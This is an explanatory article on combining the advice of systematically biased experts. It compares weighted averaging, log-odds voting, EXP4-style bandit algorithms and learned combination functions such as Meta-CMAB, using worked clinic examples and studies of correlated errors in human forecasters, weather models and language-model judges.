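# Whether a learned function over expert advice and confidence can beat weighted averaging when the experts are systematically biased

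## The problem of combining biased experts

Expert aggregation combines the judgements of several people or models into one estimate or decision. Journal editors combine referees' reports, hospitals combine doctors' opinions, and software developers combine the scores that several language models give to the same answer. Most take an average, sometimes giving extra weight to the experts they trust most. Averaging works well when the experts' errors are scattered, but badly when they err in the same direction. A decision-maker who keeps a record of past advice and its results might do better by learning a different way to combine the advice.

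Suppose four doctors advise a clinic on a stream of patients, each of whom can receive one of two treatments. Each doctor examines the patient and estimates, from 0 to 1, the chance that each treatment will work. The clinic combines the estimates, gives one treatment, and learns weeks later whether the patient recovered.

An *expert* here is any person or model, skilled or not, that gives advice on a case. *Advice* is the expert's estimate for the case, or for each option in it. An expert may also give a *stated confidence*, which is an estimate of how reliable the advice is. *How Expert Confidence Can Improve Collective Decision-Making in Contextual Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (Abels, Lenaerts and colleagues) uses a scale on which 1 is a perfect expert, 0.5 is one no better than chance, and 0 is the worst possible expert. A doctor can state one confidence for all patients or a separate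 one for each. *Feedback* is the record of outcomes, here the patients' recoveries. *Aggregation* combines all the advice into one estimate or choice. A simple average counts every expert equally, while a weighted average gives them different weights, which are nonnegative and sum to one.

The clinic's aggregation rule can use the ratings alone, without the patients' records. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (Abels, Trianni and colleagues, 2021) presents this as an advantage for problems that a human expert can fully understand but that are hard to turn into data for an algorithm.

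### Four kinds of error

Suppose a treatment's true chance of success for a certain patient is 0.70. The table gives four sets of ratings, each with a different fault.

| Fault | Ratings by the four doctors | Simple average |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | 0.60, 0.80, 0.65, 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Constant offset in one doctor | 0.90, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.75 |
| One doctor's advice opposite to the truth | 0.30, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.60 |
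| Error shared by three doctors | 0.30, 0.30, 0.30, 0.70 | 0.40 |

Random errors have no pattern. Those in the table cancel exactly, which is luck with only four doctors, but the average tends to get closer to the truth as the clinic asks more doctors.

The doctor with the constant offset rates every treatment 0.20 too high for every patient. Averaging that doctor's ratings with those of three accurate colleagues reduces the error to 0.05. The error would cancel if another doctor rated everything 0.20 too low, and would stay at 0.20 if all four had the same offset. An offset that applies equally to both treatments does not change which one is rated higher, but overrating only surgery can.

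Advice that is the opposite of the truth is worse for an average but more useful to a clinic that recognises the inversion. The doctor in the table reports 1 minus the true chance, so a treatment with a true chance of 0.70 is rated 0.30, and one with a true chance of 0.20 is rated 0.80. Averaging that doctor with one accurate colleague gives every treatment a score of 0.50, which no longer distinguishes good treatments from bad. A weighted average can at best set the doctor's weight to zero, whereas a clinic that knew of the inversion could subtract each rating from 1 to recover the true chance exactly. Complete inversion is a limiting case. Abels and colleagues simulate a scale of advice that runs from perfect through random to completely inverted.

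Shared error is error that several experts make on the same cases. In a doctoral thesis, Abels (2024) gives the example of a senior doctor who passes on a misreading of symptoms to junior doctors. If three of the clinic's four doctors trained under such a doctor, they may be accurate on most patients but all be wrong about patients with those symptoms. Hiring ten more of the senior doctor's students would lower the average further, from 0.40 towards 0.30.

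The offset, the inversion and the shared misreading are all forms of *systematic bias*, meaning error that recurs in a regular direction or pattern, so that more advice of the same kind does not cancel it. These forms can overlap, since an offset common to all the doctors is also a shared error. A doctor may be biased in this sense without being prejudiced, for example after training in a hospital with a different mix of patients.

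There is an exact account of what averaging removes. Krogh and Vedelsby proved it for squared error in 1994, and Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, derived related results for a wide range of other error measures. For any single case:

squared error of the average = mean squared error of the experts − mean squared distance of the experts from their own average

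The last term measures how much the experts disagree. For the random errors in the table, both terms on the right are 0.00625, so they cancel and the average is exact. For the shared error, the doctors' mean squared error is 0.12 and their disagreement is only 0.03. The difference, 0.09, is the squared error of the average, which misses by 0.30. Because disagreement cannot be negative, a simple average never has a larger squared error than its members have on average. It can still do far worse than the best member, as it does here compared with the one doctor who avoided the shared misreading.

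Adding experts reduces error less when their errors tend to be in the same direction. Suppose each of N experts has a mean squared error of a, and the product of any two experts' errors averages c. In a later version of their paper, Abels and colleagues note that equal weights are then optimal and that the mean squared error of the average is (a − c)/N + c. With a = 0.04 and c = 0, this error is 0.01 for four experts and 0.0004 for a hundred. With c = 0.02, it is 0.025 for four experts and 0.0202 for a hundred, and adding more experts cannot bring it below 0.02.

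### How common shared error is

Human experts' errors seem to be modestly correlated, and language models' errors much more so. *The Oracle's Fingerprint (2026)* cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters' errors, and reports a mean correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three language models on 568 forecasting questions.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven developers on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The models' errors had a mean correlation of 0.391, so Kohli calculates that the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, or 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391). All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than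 one such item. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was less accurate than the best single model on multiple-choice questions about Colombian law (84.3% versus 90.5%). On questions that models got wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, though some of that is probably chance, given 15 models and a short list of options.

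Stronger models have since overtaken many of those in these tests, but that is not a good reason to expect the problem to fade. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the more accurate models were, the more they agreed with each other on the questions they got wrong.

Some of the models' bias differs from one model to the next, and that part cancels when their judgments are combined. In tests of language models as judges of sentiment and toxicity, *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that panels of three different models had 37% and 35% less bias than single judges, so most of the bias remained. Agreement among the judges does not show that a panel is free of bias. Shin and Sala (2026) point out in *VoirDire* that judges may agree because they all favour long, well-formatted or fluent answers, and that the scores alone cannot be used to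 distinguish this from agreement about quality.

Known outcomes can be used to correct a bias that all the experts share. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) had six language models predict how people in 12 countries would answer 60 survey questions, and found that 58% of the variance in error was common to all six. Averaging the models did not remove this shared error. Zerhoudi then used the real survey results for seven of the countries to measure how far the models' average was off for each answer, and subtracted that offset from the predictions for the other five. The mean error fell from 0.194 to 0.129. The correction worked because about two thirds of the shared error was the same in every country; offsets taken from unrelated questions made the predictions worse.

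### Two meanings of "biased training data"

"Biased training data" can refer to two problems. The first is that the experts may have learned from biased data. In their 2021 simulations, Abels and colleagues trained each artificial expert on a distorted copy of the task and then had it advise on the real one. The combining rule learned from real outcomes, so the experts' mistakes appeared as differences between their advice and those outcomes.

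The bias may instead be in the data that the combining rule learns from. Suppose the clinic records a treatment as a success whenever the patient does not come back, and patients who fare badly after surgery tend to go to another hospital. Surgery with a true success rate of 0.50 may then appear in the records at 0.70. Judged against these records, a doctor who overrates surgery by 0.20 looks perfect and an accurate doctor looks too pessimistic. Any rule fitted to them will favour the doctor who overrates surgery, even if more records of the same kind are added.

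A rule can learn to correct the experts' bias only to the extent that the feedback it learns from is free of the same bias. The 2021 simulations were designed to meet this condition, but in a working clinic someone has to check whether it holds.

### Contextual bandits and regret

The clinic also sees only the outcome of the treatment it gives. After giving drug A, it can check all four doctors' ratings of drug A against the result, but it can't check their ratings of drug B.

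Researchers call a problem of this form a *contextual bandit*, after the slot machine, and often call the options "arms". In each round, the chooser sees information about the case or the options (the context), picks one option, and receives only that option's reward. The chooser therefore has to try options whose value is uncertain as well as those that look best so far. This exploration is risky with patients, and Abels and colleagues give that as a reason to consult experts, whose advice reduces the need to explore.

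The usual measure of performance is *regret*, the reward lost compared with a stated benchmark. Two benchmarks are in use:

- **The best option.** Add up what the best option in each round would have been expected to earn, and subtract what the chooser earned.
- **The best single expert.** Take what the chooser would have earned by following one expert throughout, choosing that expert with hindsight, and subtract what the chooser earned. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) sets this as the goal for bandits with expert advice. The figure is negative when the combined decisions beat every individual expert.

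A method's measured performance can depend heavily on the benchmark. Suppose that for each of 1,000 patients, one treatment works with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and that the better treatment varies from patient to patient. Always choosing the better treatment would produce 800 recoveries on average, and tossing a coin would produce 500. Following one of the four doctors throughout would produce 520, 480, 450 or 400, depending on the doctor. A method that follows the best doctor from the start has zero regret against the best expert, but it produces 280 fewer recoveries than the best option and only 20 more than tossing a coin.

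The clinic could have done better by always giving the treatment that the worst doctor advised against. This would produce 600 recoveries, a regret of −80 against the best expert. Abels and colleagues criticise the best-expert benchmark because it makes poor results look acceptable when all the experts are poor. They therefore reported their 2021 results as reward earned, rather than as regret against the best expert as in 2020.

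### The question and its origin

Axel Abels, Tom Lenaerts, Vito Trianni and Ann Nowé, a group in Brussels and Rome, framed the problem of combining systematically biased experts as whether a function learned from past advice, stated confidence and outcomes can beat a weighted average. In 2020, Abels and colleagues added stated confidence to EXP4, a family of bandit algorithms that raises the weight of experts whose advice has earned reward. *Collective Decision-Making as a Contextual Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, also from 2020, proposed Meta-CMAB, which treats the experts' advice as the context of a new bandit problem and learns how it relates to reward. In a 2021 paper, Abels and colleagues turned to biased experts, hypothesizing that "there are patterns in the experts' advice" that weighted averages cannot properly exploit. *Wisdom from Diversity* (2025) extends the work to mixed groups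 of people and language models.

Defenders of weighted averaging hold that averaging with a few sensible weights, or with none, captures most of what a panel knows and needs little data. Abels and colleagues hold that a learned function can also use advice that is biased or even inverted. *Expertise Trees Resolve Knowledge Limitations in Collective Decision-Making* (2023) argues that an expert's weight should depend on the kind of case. Kohli doubts that the choice of method matters much for panels of language models, and looks instead for experts whose errors are more independent. The disagreements are about how each method performs under systematic bias, how useful stated confidence is, whether weights must vary with the case, and how much feedback, and of what quality, a learned function needs.

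## The case for weighted averaging

Mathematical results support averaging in three situations, though they rest on different assumptions. If a clinic knows nothing about how its doctors differ, it has no reason to favour any of them and may as well count them equally. If it knows how often each doctor is right, it can give the better doctors more weight. Most clinics cannot be sure who is good, but they can keep records and adjust the weights as results come in.

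### Equal weights

The oldest argument is Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, which concerns groups that decide by majority vote whether a proposition is true. It assumes that each member has the same probability of being right, that this probability is greater than 0.5, and that members vote independently, so one member's mistake does not make another's more likely. Under these assumptions, the majority is more likely to be right than any single member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

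If three doctors are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78% of the time, and a majority of eleven such doctors is right 92% of the time. But if the three doctors are each right only 40% of the time, their majority is right 35% of the time, and adding more such doctors lowers that figure further.

Real voters are rarely independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2019), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that independence is in tension with competence. This could happen in medicine, where doctors become competent partly by reading the same research and so share its mistakes. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that larger groups are more reliable, but that the infallibility of huge groups follows only from unjustified premises. In an earlier paper (2012), they proved a jury theorem under weaker premises, in which large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups.

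The usual example for numerical estimates is a competition, reported by Francis Galton in 1907, to guess the weight of an ox. The guesses ranged from below 900 pounds to above 1,500, but their average was 1,198 pounds and the ox weighed 1,197. *Rescuing Collective Wisdom when the Average Group Opinion Is Wrong* (Laan, Madirolas and de Polavieja, 2017) traces the general justification for averaging numbers to Jensen's inequality. If the penalty for error is convex, meaning each further step away from the truth adds at least as much penalty as the one before, the average does at least as well as an expert picked at random. The earlier result for squared error is a special case.

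Averaging can do worse than picking an expert at random when the loss function is not convex. Suppose a drug works only if the dose is within 5 mg of the right one, 70 mg, and two doctors recommend 70 mg while two recommend 30 mg. Following a randomly chosen doctor's advice has a 50% chance of success, but the average dose of 50 mg is certain to fail.

Jensen's inequality does not say how much averaging helps. For experts of similar skill, the answer is the formula (a − c)/N + c, which follows from a short calculation. On any one case, the error of the average is the sum of the N experts' errors divided by N. Squaring it gives N squares of individual errors and N(N − 1) products of two different experts' errors, all divided by N². If each square averages a over many cases, and each product averages c, the expected squared error of the average is

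[N × a + N(N − 1) × c] / N² = (a − c)/N + c

A single expert has an expected squared error of a, so the gain from averaging is (a − c)(N − 1)/N. The gain is largest when the experts are individually poor but err in different ways. Averaging four experts achieves 75% of the maximum possible gain, and averaging ten achieves 90%.

According to Abels and colleagues, the simple average is the best linear combination when the experts do better than chance, are about equally skilled, and every pair of them is equally correlated. The first condition matters because, if every expert's ratings ran opposite to the truth, the best linear rule would give every rating a negative weight, which no average can do.

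Small violations of the other conditions do little harm. Suppose the clinic's four doctors each have an expected squared error of 0.04, but three trained together and their errors have a pairwise covariance of c = 0.02, while the fourth's errors are independent of theirs. The simple average has an expected squared error of 0.0175. The best weights, 0.2 for each of the three and 0.4 for the fourth, reduce it only to 0.016.

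Equal weights also make sense when the decision-maker cannot tell the experts apart. Kahn (2012), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, shows that experts with the same accuracy and the same correlation ρ between every pair should get equal weights, and that N of them together are N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) times as informative as one. This ratio approaches 1/ρ as N grows. Kohli applied the same expression to nine language models, and with Kohli's correlation of 0.391, even a thousand such models would equal fewer than 2.6 independent votes.

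Simple averages have done well in practice. Winkler and Poses concluded in 1993 that simple averages seemed to do at least as well as more elaborate methods for forecasts of yes-or-no events (cited in Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017, *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*). Kahn calls this the prevailing wisdom and notes that complex models need more training data than human experts usually provide.

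### Weights from known competence

Now suppose the clinic knows how often each doctor is right. Three doctors vote on whether to operate. The first is right 80% of the time and the other two 70% of the time. How much more should the first doctor's vote count?

For independent votes on a question with two answers, there is an exact solution, which Nitzan and Paroush found in 1982. An expert who is right with probability p should get the weight

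ln(p / (1 − p))

which is the logarithm of the odds that the expert is right. The group adds up the weights on each side and follows the heavier side.

The formula comes from Bayes' rule. A doctor who is right 80% of the time is four times as likely to vote for an operation when it is needed as when it is not, so that vote multiplies the odds that it is needed by 4. If the doctors' errors are independent, the clinic can multiply the factors from all their votes. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so this doctor's vote gets a weight of ln 4. Berend and Kontorovich, in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, point out that the rule also assumes that the two answers are equally likely before anyone votes. This is easy to relax, but the independence assumption is more restrictive.

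In the example, the first doctor gets a weight of ln 4 = 1.39 and the other two get ln(7/3) = 0.85 each. The two weaker doctors have a combined weight of 1.69, so they outvote the first when they agree. The weighted vote is therefore the same as a simple majority, and it is right 82.6% of the time, slightly more often than the best doctor alone.

If the doctors are instead right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, the weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. The two weaker doctors can no longer outvote the best one, so the clinic follows the best doctor and is right 90% of the time. A simple majority would be right only 79% of the time.

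An expert who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one who is right less often gets a negative weight. A doctor who is right 30% of the time gets a weight of −0.85 and is just as useful as one who is right 70% of the time, whose weight is 0.85. The optimal rule is therefore a weighted vote but, strictly speaking, not always a weighted average, because the weights in an average cannot be negative.

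Berend and Kontorovich also prove that the rule's chance of a wrong decision is at most e^(−Φ/2), where Φ is the sum of each expert's weight times p − 1/2. For fifty independent doctors who are each right 70% of the time, Φ is about 8.5, so the chance of error is at most about 1.4%. Adding an expert never lowers Φ, because the weight and p − 1/2 always have the same sign. So if the clinic knows every doctor's competence and the errors are independent, consulting another doctor never makes the decision less reliable.

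In practice, the clinic has to estimate p from past cases. A doctor who has been right in all five recorded cases has an estimated p of 1, and therefore an infinite weight. Berend and Kontorovich show that the clinic can avoid this problem by starting from a prior belief about how competent doctors are. If the prior treats every level of competence as equally likely, a doctor who has been right k times out of m gets a weight of ln((k + 1)/(m − k + 1)), which is 1.79 for five out of five.

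Similarly, for numerical ratings, if the experts' errors are independent and average to zero, the best weight for each expert is proportional to 1 divided by that expert's mean squared error. Suppose three doctors have mean squared errors of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.04. The best weights are then 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, which give an expected squared error of 0.0067, compared with 0.01 for equal weights.

The clinic does not have to get these weights exactly right. Klein and Sprenger (2013), in *Modeling individual expertise in group judgments*, asked when unequal weights beat equal ones, and proved that either of two conditions is enough for independent, unbiased experts:

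- Better experts never get less weight than worse ones, and the ratio between any two weights is no more extreme than the ratio between the best weights.
- Every expert's weight lies between the equal weight, 1/N, and that expert's best weight.

In the example, giving the best doctor a weight of 1/2 and the others 1/4 each meets both conditions. It reduces the expected squared error to 0.0075, which achieves three quarters of the possible improvement over equal weights. The condition on individual weights allows some mistakes in ranking the experts. If the best weights are 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, then weights of 0.35, 0.40 and 0.25 still beat equal weights, although they give the second-best expert the most weight. But in the example with the doctors, giving a weight of 1/2 to one of the two weaker doctors and 1/4 to each of the others raises the error to 0.0131, which is worse than equal weights.

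Klein and Sprenger then extended the analysis to biased experts. Suppose the three doctors in the example all rate treatments 0.20 too high, in addition to making random errors with variances of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.04. The expected squared error is now 0.050 with equal weights and 0.0467 with the best weights. The best weights reduce the error by as much as they did without the bias, but both figures include 0.04 from the bias, which no weighted average can remove.

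Unequal weights can also increase the error. Suppose only the most consistent doctor is biased, and rates treatments 0.30 too high. If a clinic gives this doctor a weight of 2/3 for being consistent, its expected squared error is 0.0467, compared with 0.02 under equal weights. Under Klein and Sprenger's condition, unequal weights are sure to help only if they also make the average bias smaller, which excludes this case. The clinic should therefore judge doctors by how close their ratings come to the truth, not by how much those ratings vary.

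Klein and Sprenger prove that unequal weights still beat equal weights when the experts' errors are correlated, provided that the experts with more weight are less correlated with the rest of the group than the others are.

### Weights learned from the track record

When the clinic does not know how good its doctors are, it can start with equal weights and change them after every patient. EXP4 does this for bandit problems like the clinic's, and *Explore no more* (Neu, 2015) gives a version called EXP4-IX. The example below shows one round of EXP4-IX with two drugs and four doctors who still have equal weights of 0.25.

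1. Each doctor divides a probability of 1 between the two drugs. The doctors put 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 on drug A, so the weighted average for drug A is 0.55.
2. The clinic chooses at random, with a 55% chance of drug A and a 45% chance of drug B. It happens to choose drug A.
3. The patient does not recover, which counts as a loss of 1. A recovery would have counted as 0.
4. The clinic divides the loss by the chance it had of choosing drug A, plus a small constant γ. With γ = 0.05 this gives 1 / (0.55 + 0.05) = 1.67. Drug B gets an estimated loss of 0, because nobody tried it.
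5. The clinic charges each doctor the estimated loss times the probability that the doctor put on drug A, which comes to 1.50, 1.00, 0.83 and 0.33. It multiplies each doctor's weight by e^(−η × charge), where η = 0.1 sets the speed of learning, and rescales the weights to sum to one. They are now about 0.236, 0.248, 0.252 and 0.265.

The doctor who most favoured drug A has lost the most weight in the average. One patient changes the weights only a little, but the effects multiply from patient to patient, so a doctor who is regularly worse than the others soon has almost no influence.

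Dividing by the probability of each choice corrects for the missing results. If the clinic gives a drug to only one patient in ten, it sees only a tenth of that drug's failures, so each one it sees must count about ten times. Without γ, the estimates would be right on average but could vary wildly, because a failure of a drug with a 1% chance of being chosen would count as 100. With γ = 0.05, it counts as about 17, which makes the estimates slightly too low but much steadier.

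Older versions of EXP4 also made some choices completely at random, to keep testing every option. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* gives a proof that this is unnecessary for a guarantee about average regret, and Neu proved the same for a guarantee that holds with high probability. A clinic can therefore avoid these random choices, which would keep giving some patients bad treatments.

Neu's guarantee is about regret against the best single expert. For K options, N experts and T rounds, and with η = 2γ = √(2 ln N / (KT)), the regret of EXP4-IX is at most

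2√(2KT ln N) + (√(2KT / ln N) + 1) × ln(2/δ)

with probability at least 1 − δ, for any δ above zero. The bound grows with the square root of T, so the average regret per patient shrinks towards zero. It also grows slowly with the number of experts: a hundred times as many doctors, 400 instead of four, only about doubles the leading term.

The strongest argument for learning weights this way is that the guarantee holds for any sequence of outcomes, even if the experts are incompetent, dependent on each other or biased. But the guarantee is loose. With two drugs, four doctors and 1,000 patients, the bound at 95% probability is about 351 more failures than the best doctor would have, which is close to useless. With a million patients, it is about 11,000 more, or roughly 1% of patients. These are worst-case figures, and actual results are usually better.

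The benchmark is a more serious limitation, since even the best doctor may perform poorly. Abels and colleagues therefore add a term to the bound for the gap between the best expert and the truth. This term grows in proportion to T, so adding patients does not make it negligible. They also found that EXP4-IX tends to put nearly all its weight on one expert, which leaves little averaging.

### Adding an inverted copy of each expert

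A simple change makes EXP4 more useful when some experts are worse than chance. For every doctor, the clinic adds an imaginary colleague who always gives the opposite advice. If the doctor puts 0.9 on drug A, the imaginary colleague puts 0.1 on it. The algorithm then treats the imaginary colleagues like any other experts.

In the earlier example with 1,000 patients, the copy of the worst doctor raises the benchmark from 520 recoveries to 600. Having eight experts instead of four increases the leading term of the bound by about 22%.

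Abels and colleagues found that when the real experts were all better than chance, the copies only slowed the algorithm down, since it had to learn to ignore twice as many experts. The copies also help most when there are only two options. With ten treatments, the clinic mostly learns what to avoid from a bad doctor's favourite, and the treatment that the doctor rates lowest may not be the best.

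Inverted copies bring a weighted average closer to a general linear function, because giving weight to a copy has the same effect as giving negative weight to the original and adding a constant. Abels and colleagues accept this, and add that when Leo Breiman fitted unrestricted weights to the predictions of several models in 1996, the weights typically came close to summing to one anyway. Weighted averaging can therefore handle an expert whose advice is inverted. But inverted copies don't correct narrower biases. If a doctor overrates only surgery, the copy underrates surgery, and if a doctor misreads one set of symptoms, the copy is wrong about patients without those symptoms.

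### A test on temperature forecasts

Weather forecasting is a good test of learned weights because forecasters have several models with known biases and find out the true temperature every day. In *Contribution of Expert Aggregation to Temperature Prediction Part I*, Pfitzner, Wintenberger and colleagues (2026) combined forecasts for 33 French weather stations from March 2020 to September 2023. The experts were all computer forecasts, and all could be scored each time, so there was no need to correct for the probability of choosing a particular expert.

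Three of the eleven experts were weather models, and three were versions of the same models that a machine-learning method had already corrected for systematic errors. The other five were low, middle and high estimates from a set of forecasts, such as a temperature that the true one had only a 10% chance of falling below. The low and high estimates are biased by design. The researchers included them because a weighted average always falls between its coldest and warmest experts, and without these estimates the true temperature was often outside that range.

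In tests, four algorithms that raise or lower the experts' weights after each forecast worked better when they penalized an expert for pulling the average in the wrong direction rather than simply for being wrong. If the average was too warm, for example, a forecast that was much too cold could still gain weight, because giving it more weight would have lowered the average. With this change, the algorithms are designed to match the best fixed weighted average instead of the best single expert.

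The main comparison was with the National Blend of Models, which the US National Weather Service uses. It subtracts each expert's estimated recent bias, then averages the corrected forecasts, giving more weight to experts with smaller recent errors. The table shows the root-mean-square error, which counts large misses more heavily than small ones.

| Forecast | Error (°C) |
|---|---|
| IFS, a European weather model, uncorrected | 1.95 |
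| IFS, corrected by machine learning | 1.42 |
| Simple average of all experts | 1.41 |
| Best single expert, chosen with hindsight | 1.37 |
| National Blend of Models | 1.31 |
| The four learned weighted averages | 1.24 to 1.25 |
| Best fixed weighted average, chosen with hindsight | 1.23 |

Learned weights were more accurate overall. The best of the four algorithms, BOA, had significantly smaller errors than the National Blend in 93% of the combinations of station and forecast length. Its error was also within 0.01°C of that of the best fixed weights, which nobody could have known in advance.

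However, the algorithms made poor use of the biased experts. These experts' weights soon fell to almost zero because their forecasts were usually poor. For about ten days in the middle of one December, every expert except two of the low estimates forecast temperatures that were too warm for Chamonix, in the French Alps. Those two were the only good experts during that period, but their weights stayed near zero. The algorithms base weights on each expert's accumulated record, so ten good days were too few to offset hundreds of bad ones.

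Pfitzner and colleagues tried making the algorithms forget old results. With a memory of 500 days, the weights changed much faster, but still too slowly for the cold spell. Shorter memories also made the forecasts less accurate on average, although even a 60-day memory beat the best single expert.

The National Blend has the opposite weakness. It corrects every expert's forecasts, so it keeps using them all with fairly similar weights. But correcting a deliberately low forecast moves it towards the middle, so it no longer serves as a warning of unusual cold. On the largest errors, the National Blend and the learned weights did not differ by a statistically significant amount.

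The most accurate forecasts in the study came from using both bias correction and weighting, so the study does not show that weighting makes correction unnecessary. Machine learning had already corrected three of the experts, which reduced the error of the IFS model by more than 0.5°C. Weighting reduced it by less than 0.2°C more. The cold spell also shows a weakness of any method that gives each expert one slowly changing weight, because an expert who is usually wrong may be right in the cases that matter most.

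### Averages of well-calibrated probabilities

Statisticians who work on weighted averaging have also raised an objection to it that applies even when the experts have no bias. A forecaster is *calibrated* if events they give a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that any weighted average of two or more different calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated, unless all the weight is on one of them. Lichtendahl and colleagues note that the average is underconfident.

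Suppose half of all patients need an operation, and two doctors each run a different test that is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Each doctor reports a probability of 0.8 after a positive test and 0.2 after a negative one, and is perfectly calibrated. When both doctors report 0.8, their average is also 0.8. But two independent positive tests are much stronger evidence than one, and 94% of patients who test positive on both need the operation.

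Averaging loses this information because it treats a second expert who agrees as if they were only repeating the first. Adding the log-odds, as in the rule for votes, gives the right answer. The sum ln 4 + ln 4 is ln 16, which corresponds to odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. A weighted average cannot reach 94% because it cannot exceed the highest rating.

How much the average's underconfidence matters depends on how the clinic uses the average. If the clinic only wants to know which patient needs the operation more, it may not matter, since patients with higher averages still tend to have higher true probabilities. If the clinic operates only when the probability is above 90%, it will turn away patients who should have surgery because their averages are too low.

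Ranjan and Gneiting's solution is to transform the weighted average with a curve from the beta family, which pushes the result towards 0 or 1 where necessary. *Combining predictive distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2013) later extended the approach from yes-or-no events to forecasts of quantities such as stock returns and daily maximum temperatures. The clinic has to fit the curve to past outcomes, so this is already a learned function, though a small one with only two parameters and the weighted average as its single input.

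The correction matters less when the experts share most of their information. In an example by Kahn, two slightly overconfident experts put the probability of an event at 70% and 80%. If their forecasts are independent, the best combined estimate is 88%, which is higher than either. If the correlation between them is 0.95, the best estimate is 76%, close to the simple average of 75%. Kahn also simulated ten experts and found that averages did clearly worse than log-odds methods when correlations were low, but about as well at a correlation of 0.5. Language models' errors are often correlated about that strongly or more, so underconfidence is probably a smaller problem for them than shared error.

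## The case for learning the combination function

A weighted average is only one of many ways to turn several ratings into a prediction. A clinic could also subtract a fixed amount from the ratings, reverse one doctor's advice, or treat agreement between two particular doctors as a warning sign. Abels and colleagues assume that some function, which they write as ℰ, converts all the experts' advice and confidence about an option into that option's expected reward:

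expected reward ≈ ℰ(advice 1, confidence 1, …, advice N, confidence N)

The clinic does not know this function but can estimate it from the patients it treats, just as it could estimate how recovery depends on age or blood pressure. Each patient provides one example, which pairs the doctors' ratings of the treatment with the outcome.

Every weighted average is a function of the experts' advice and confidence, so the best such function is at least as accurate as the best weighted average. For squared error, the best function predicts the average outcome of all cases with the same ratings. Suppose the four doctors rate a treatment at 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7, and only 30% of patients with these ratings recover. The best prediction is then 0.30, but no weighted average can go below the lowest rating, 0.70.

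Even the best function cannot recover information missing from the experts' ratings, so it gives the same prediction for two patients with the same ratings but different prospects.

Estimating the function is also much harder than defining it. If four doctors rate treatments from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, there are 14,641 possible sets of ratings, and most will never appear in the clinic's records. The clinic therefore has to assume a shape for the function. It might choose a *linear* function, which multiplies each rating by a weight and adds the results, perhaps with a constant called the *intercept*. A more flexible function can capture more patterns but leaves more to estimate, and if it is fitted to only a few cases, it can easily do worse than a simple average.

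### Origins of the idea

The hypothesis grew out of attempts to improve weighted averaging. In their 2020 work on EXP4, Abels and colleagues asked experts to estimate each option's reward separately, whereas earlier versions had asked them to divide a probability of 1 among the options. A doctor who knows drug A well but has never used drug B can rate drug A at 0.8 on its own. If the doctor had to divide a probability between the drugs, a guess about drug B would change the number for drug A. Separate ratings suit a learned function better because each option's ratings describe that option alone.

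Also in 2020, Abels and colleagues considered treating the experts as the options of a bandit problem, a method they call Meta-MAB. The clinic counts how often each doctor's advice has led to recovery, randomly draws a plausible success rate for each doctor based on these counts, and follows the doctor with the highest draw. Because the draws are random, the clinic sometimes follows doctors with short records and learns more about them. But it follows only one doctor at a time, so it never combines their knowledge.

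Meta-CMAB also uses a second bandit problem, but the clinic again chooses between treatments, with the doctors' ratings as the information about each one. The clinic can then use any existing contextual bandit algorithm to learn how ratings relate to recovery. Abels and three coauthors published the full conference paper on the method in November 2020.

The first version of Abels and colleagues' paper on expert bias, from June 2021, applied the method to systematic bias and still included confidence in the function. The revised version, published in *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023, focuses on linear combinations of advice alone. It also adds regret bounds and compares Meta-CMAB with stronger algorithms, including a version of EXP4 with an inverted copy of each expert. It makes the narrower claim that the best linear combination of the ratings is often better than any average of them. In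 *Wisdom from Diversity*, the group returned to weighted averages, but with weights that vary by case.

Learning how to combine predictions is much older than Meta-CMAB. David Wolpert introduced *stacking* in 1992, and Leo Breiman developed a version based on regression in 1996. Stacking fits the weights of several predictors on cases the predictors did not learn from. Otherwise, a predictor that had memorised its training cases would look perfect and get nearly all the weight.

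Breiman recommended keeping the weights nonnegative. This constraint does little harm when all the predictors have learned the right task from good data, since none is then likely to be worse than chance. Abels and colleagues consider experts who may have learned from distorted data, so they allow negative weights. Unlike ordinary stacking, Meta-CMAB must also learn from incomplete outcomes. Breiman's method starts with a complete set of known outcomes, but the clinic learns only the outcomes of the treatments it gives, so its choices determine what data it will have.

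### How Meta-CMAB works

In their 2021 version, Abels and colleagues use a standard algorithm called LinUCB, which assumes that the function is linear. They chose it partly because its weights are easy to interpret. For each new patient, the clinic takes the following steps:

1. For each treatment, it lists the doctors' ratings. This list is the advice vector, y. With four doctors, it might be (0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.2).
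2. It fits one weight per doctor to the records of past patients, using *ridge regression*. This method finds the weights that minimise the sum of squared prediction errors plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. The λ term keeps the weights from becoming extreme when there are few records.
3. It multiplies each rating by the doctor's weight and adds up the results. The sum, θ·y, is the treatment's predicted value.
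4. It adds an exploration bonus, α√(yᵀA⁻¹y). The matrix A summarises the advice vectors of the treatments it has given so far, and α sets how much the clinic explores. The expression under the root is proportional to the variance of the prediction, so the bonus is larger when the clinic has seen few similar sets of ratings.
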